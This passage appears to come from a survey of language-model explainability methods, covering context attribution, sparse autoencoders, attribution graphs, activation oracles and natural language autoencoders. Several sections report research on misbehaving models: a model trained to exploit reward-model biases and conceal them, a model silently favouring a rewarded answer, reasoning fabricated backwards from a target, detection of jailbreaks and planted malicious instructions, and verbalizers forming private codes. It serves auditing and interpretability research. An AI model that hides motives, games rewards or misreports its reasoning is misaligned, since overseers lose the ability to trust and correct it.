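The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail for every model or question. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere and the problem disappears. The plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change. Raising the income on the form and running the model again would also answer the applicant's question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

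### Starting from a stated question

Defenders of attribution can accept much of this and reply that a user should first state a question, then choose a method that suits it and test the method on cases where the answer is known. Suppose, for example, that one medical sensor records a sign of disease plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical association with the disease, yet *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give weight to such variables. This would mislead a doctor who wants to know which readings indicate disease, but it would be correct for an engineer who wants to know which readings the model uses.

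The reply is sound, but a user with a precise question can often answer it by rerunning the model on a changed input, as the loan applicant can. Attribution is therefore most useful when there are too many changes to try. For example, when a language model answers from long documents, its prompt may contain hundreds of sentences, any of which could have led to the answer.

### Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

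*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution and measures a passage's importance by how much less probable the model's answer becomes without it. Context attribution looks for the passage that caused the model to make a statement, while an ordinary citation points to one that supports the statement. If a model misreads a passage, its answer may have no support in the prompt, but deleting that passage would still change the answer's probability.

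The direct method is to leave out one passage at a time, which takes one run per passage. Like deleting words one at a time, it also fails when two passages contain the same fact. ContextCite instead removes a random set of sentences in each run, half of them on average, and records the probability of the original answer. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability, on a logarithmic scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Each run only scores an existing answer, which takes less time than generating a new answer.

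To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also removed random sets of sentences and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source in more than 95 per cent of cases.

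The same group later used the model's internals to reduce the computation needed. Attention weights are available from the original run, but averaging them over all heads works well for some models and badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of random deletions. Training is done once per model and takes the equivalent of 64,000 runs. Each new attribution then takes less than half the time of a single run and does about as well on deletion tests as a separate fit to each answer, which takes at least 32 runs. At 32 runs per fit, AT2 uses less computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

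*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image while the model is still reasoning, with almost no overhead. The method's training data includes only cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users have most reason to investigate.

Other researchers have reduced the computation that leave-one-out itself requires. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the number of runs by reusing cached calculations, substituting a smaller model and examining the context hierarchically. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the context. Instead of deleting passages, they give each one an adjustable setting that gradually reduces the attention it receives, and calculate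 how the answer's probability changes when all the settings move in random directions. The proof requires stability, meaning that the terms for increasingly complex interactions among the settings shrink quickly. The number of runs then grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε for an error of ε, and they proved that no method with the same kind of access can do better in general.

Each of these runs requires more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on one prompt with 12 passages, using a model with about a billion weights. They directly measured the passage containing the answer and checked that the behavior of the other 11 was consistent with stability. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting the 12 passages one at a time may be faster.

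### How accurate the scores are

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite and AttriBoT with TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, and *TokenShapley* (2025), which estimates Shapley values for individual tokens. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document. Its columns show results from ContextCite's two deletion tests, "drop" for deleting the top passage and "correlation" for random deletions.

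| Method | Llama 3 8B: drop | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Qwen 3 8B: drop | Qwen 3 8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3 | 0.76 | 92.2 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

ContextCite found the most influential passages for Llama, but AttriBoT and TracLLM did about twice as well as ContextCite for Qwen, so results from one model may not carry over to another. Trinh and colleagues also point out that the tests favour methods built on the same principle. One test deletes the top passage, which closely resembles leave-one-out, and another checks how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, which ContextCite is trained to do.

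The scores can also miss indirect influence. A model may copy a number from a document into its reasoning and later base its answer on the copy. If a researcher deletes the document but keeps the reasoning fixed, the answer may hardly change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by linking each generated token to the earlier tokens that influenced it and adding up the influence along every path back to the prompt.

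### Answers that come from memory

A passage can contain the answer and still score near zero because the model had already learned the fact. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models on a set of documents and comparing the passages' scores before and after training. The overlap between the two rankings of passages was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the four methods tended to give lower scores after training.

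They count this as a failure, arguing that a passage that contributes to the answer still contributes when the model has learned the same fact. That is debatable. If the question is whether the answer would change without the passage, a low score is correct for a model that has memorized the fact. But it would be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant, because a person may need it to check the answer.

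Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to separate passages whose content the model had learned in training from passages that were new to it. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Attribution methods don't label passages as learned or new, so they had to invent rules for converting scores into labels. The rules don't seem to explain the low accuracy, though, because no threshold on the scores separated the two kinds of passage.

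The model's activations may contain better evidence. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a text leaves measurable traces in the activations of nine model variants, but it does not claim to identify the source of any individual answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When the researchers paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probes attributed 92 per cent of the answers to memory, so they were not merely detecting that a passage was present. The model also made more errors when it relied on the wrong source, up to about 70 per cent more when it followed a misleading passage instead of its memory. But all the probes became less accurate when the correct answer appeared word for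 word in an unrelated passage, which suggests that they partly rely on matching words.

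## Explanations built from internal features and circuits

Scores for the parts of a prompt show which parts an answer depended on, but not how the model used them. Describing the steps between prompt and answer requires units inside the model that people can interpret. Most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that a particular neuron was active explains very little.

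### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It does so by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation x as

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where the fⱼ are the feature directions and the aⱼ are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any one input.

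Features can share dimensions because few of them are active at once. Suppose three features share a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. If two are active at strength 1, the dot product for each is only 0.5. The network can represent a third feature in two dimensions, but the readings are less accurate when several features are active together.

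A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of strengths z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity so that the autoencoder uses few features at a time. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy it gives up to use fewer features. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this design to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

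The features come without names, so to label one, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which output tokens it makes more likely. Dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions, and researchers score each description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. A description can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every use of "stop" got a high score.

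### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are meant to show which active features led to an answer and how those features connect, which a list of active features doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a graph for a single output token on a single prompt.

The researchers first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from its input, so its features represent the block's computation and not just its activations. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. When 10 million of these features replaced the feed-forward blocks of a small 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token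 matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each token, and the scaling factors used before each block. They then add an error term equal to the difference between the real block's output and the transcoder's, so the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

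Freezing also makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. A feature can also act through other features. To measure this, the researchers take the absolute values of the influences and scale them so that those arriving at each node sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

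B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and connections that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The researchers then group features that play the same role on the prompt, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

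The finished graph describes the substitute model, which might compute the same output in a different way from the original. The last step is therefore to suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Deleting "Dallas" from the prompt could change the answer in either case, so the input scores discussed earlier would not show which had happened.

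In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the original prompt still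 mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the answer depends on an internal representation of the state.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway worked out the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other pathways estimated the size of the sum, and together the pathways produced 95. The model therefore neither carried digits, as schoolchildren do, nor looked up the whole sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation.

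Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where the model's written reasoning was misleading. The model had a target answer in advance, and the graph showed that it worked backwards from that target to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. This single case doesn't show how often the method would expose misleading reasoning.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Checking that picture by intervening on the model can take longer. Although this is fast for research, it is far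 too slow for a chatbot user who wants an answer explained.

Some failures occur because the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with three options and 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features active on the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the answer by determining where the model attended.

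Other failures come from error terms, which researchers can neither interpret nor trace back to their inputs. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. When the researchers gave Claude a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused.

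The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless other features, such as those for a familiar name, suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, but they won't appear in the graph unless the researcher thinks to add them.

A readable graph may still describe the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal changes to the original model and to the corrected substitute, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The intervention tests are also more lenient than they may appear, because researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and because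 the procedure guarantees that some effects on earlier features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### Do the features reflect what the model learned?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders with the randomized-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on image attribution maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies with randomized weights. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with random noise, drawn afresh every time the token appeared.

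A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated each feature. The scores for random and trained models were much closer to each other than to the control's. This may be because text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. An untrained model can easily have a feature for the word "Texas", because the same token always enters it as the same vector.

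The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as more abstract concepts would, while in random models they remained tied to one or a few tokens. A good interpretability score therefore shows that a feature has a describable pattern, but not that the model learned or uses it. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence of use because intervening on the features changed the model's answer.

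Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known directions from artificial activations. They made the activations by mixing 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the best recovered only 43 per cent of the directions. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. When all the directions were equally common, the best type recovered nearly all of them. The directions in these tests were random, and real features may be arranged differently.

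In a second experiment, on real language models, they held parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The similar scores suggest that these standard measures are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. They don't show that random directions are just as good, because one version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for substantial learning.

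### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing the model's real activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training computation.

By the customary measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent. That measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

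loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss, which measures prediction error, is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The score is 98 per cent, because zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction would score well. Yet reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 may take a great deal of extra training, so the reconstruction looks much worse when the comparison is in terms of computation.

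Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Gao and colleagues fit their results better by assuming that some error would remain at any size. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a brief final stage of training that also optimizes the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions significantly narrows the gap in loss.

Attribution graphs avoid the loss in quality by adding error terms, which restore the right output but don't explain the part of the computation they replace. That part could be unimportant for a question about Dallas and decisive for one about a legal clause, and the average loss doesn't show which is the case.

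### Comparisons with simple probes

If the features correspond to real concepts, they should help detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared probes trained on a small set of autoencoder features with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. They hypothesized that the features would help most when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data.

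For scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data and applies it to new examples. Adding autoencoder probes to the options gave no meaningful improvement on average. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Validation results would have been unreliable for mislabelled and shifted data, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear method, which did better on average in both cases.

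In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a practical safety task, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (instructions designed to get round a model's refusals). The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

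Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which is the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information about harmful intent. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this and other work.

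The autoencoders helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have used this difference to tell them apart. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which their early results favoured autoencoders until they found a strong enough baseline.

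### Finding hypotheses instead of detecting known concepts

Defenders of these tools reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test, because someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them directly. Features and graphs should be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming a hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more complex. They say they found mechanisms in their graphs that they would not have guessed, although they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that they did not record their guesses in advance.

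"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme before writing the line that contained it. The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. A simple probe may be enough to test for planning, but someone has to suspect it first.

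In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right ones. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap was still evidence against autoencoders, because a linear probe had found a useful direction that the autoencoders had missed. He agreed that most of the promising applications of autoencoders were in discovery.

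Tools for discovery also need to be compared with baselines. Marks mentioned an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to autoencoders. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, another of the DeepMind researchers, said it was unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's internals. The reply is a reasonable account of what the tools are for, but the evidence for it is mostly individual successes. A fair test would give two groups of researchers the same puzzling outputs and amount of time, but give only one group the graphs.

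### Improvements in 2026

Some recent work tries to make feature labels more informative about how features affect the output. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent green and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The features they fed into explained the difference. The second fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

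The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be the cause. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the output tokens and later features that each feature promoted. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the first score shows how little a conventional label may reveal about whether a feature caused an answer.

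Other researchers are trying to reduce the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the nodes of a graph and writes descriptions of the groups automatically. It uses the model's own neurons as units. This avoids training a transcoder and the reconstruction error that comes with one, but brings back the problem of neurons with several meanings. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent versions of the graph method for openly available models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

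Long conversations are also difficult to explain, because an autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports on autoencoders that read the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But the averaged features were less specific. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded in 74 per cent of cases with the averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features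 with a written description.

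## Explanations in words generated from activations

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to across many texts, so a reader has to combine several labels to explain a particular activation. Suppose the active features are "Russian", "native speaker" and "user". The list doesn't show whether the model represents the user as a native speaker of Russian or as someone asking about one. A sentence can express that difference, and it isn't limited to a fixed set of features. But another language model has to write the sentence, and it can write something fluent that the activation doesn't support.

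### Questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the software rescales the activation v to the length of the placeholder's state h and adds it:

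new state = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions an assistant had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

In one test, the models under study gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it, so the oracle could not have copied it from the text. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it also matched or beat the best method that did not use the models' internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

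An oracle's correct answer is harder to interpret when the answer is in the text. An activation encodes much of the preceding text, so the oracle can recover the words and answer from them, as anyone with the transcript could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it. The answers were also often too vague to test, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text did at least as well as such methods on one common set of tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once.

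The oracle can also guess an answer from the wording of the question. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer even if the activation contains no such representation.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Chalnev independently developed a similar method and reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that its outputs were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text.

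Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its last internal state into a guess at the original. If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training minimizes

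loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the mean activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training begins with supervised examples, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and wrote summaries of what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbalizer's first descriptions therefore imitate guesses by a model that saw the text but not the activations. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3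 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. The reward is the negative of the squared error, so training favors descriptions that allow more accurate reconstruction. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting point. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

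The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

### Descriptions checked against other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment from the attribution-graph work on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first line of the couplet again ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the real activation:

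new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to be reproducible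 through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation with a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This makes the hypothesis likely, but only retraining without those examples would show that they caused the problem.

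In the third case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, and found no sign that it had planned to deceive.

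These checks support the hypotheses, but the autoencoder may not have been necessary to form them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour in the published cases without giving the causes, and Claude Opus could guess the cause each time. They knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result weakens the argument that the method is valuable mainly for suggesting explanations nobody would otherwise consider.

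### A search for a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours rather than just list them.

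According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

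The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in more than five of every six attempts. When they could search only the early training documents, which included the invented study, they found the study almost immediately and the autoencoder gave no benefit. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model connected the habits to reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but did not make that connection.

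It is also unclear where the verbalizer got its information. Its training text contained none of the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training drew out this knowledge. That is useful to an auditor, but it means a correct description doesn't prove that the motive was present in the particular activation it describes.

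### How often the descriptions are wrong

Many statements in the descriptions are about the input text, so researchers can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions for Opus 4.6. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

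The results for open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders released by Anthropic. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations. Some of these claims may have correctly described the model's processing, which the text could not confirm. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. By contrast, Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

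Lek and colleagues also discuss a 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which tested how much the supervised start matters. The researchers trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from summaries they had asked Claude to make false. The second explained almost as much of the variance as the first (0.68 against 0.70), although a judge model rated 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible, meaning untrue of the text. The first was more truthful, but only 7.6 per cent of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21 per cent after the supervised start.

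Even in the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of the result. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, explained 0.67 of the variance.

The same researchers found that training can remove useless content. They added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Because the sentence never changed, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. The reward may still preserve false details that vary with the text, since those can help.

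### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book without describing its contents.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general form of this point. Suppose the verbalizer writes "French" for activations that represent German and "German" for those that represent French, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. The reconstructor rebuilds every activation as accurately as before, but a reader misunderstands every reference to either language. The same is true of any consistent relabelling, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will correctly understand what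 the activations represent.

The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders use private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of them, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data. The reconstructor relied on false wording that an independently trained reconstructor could not use.

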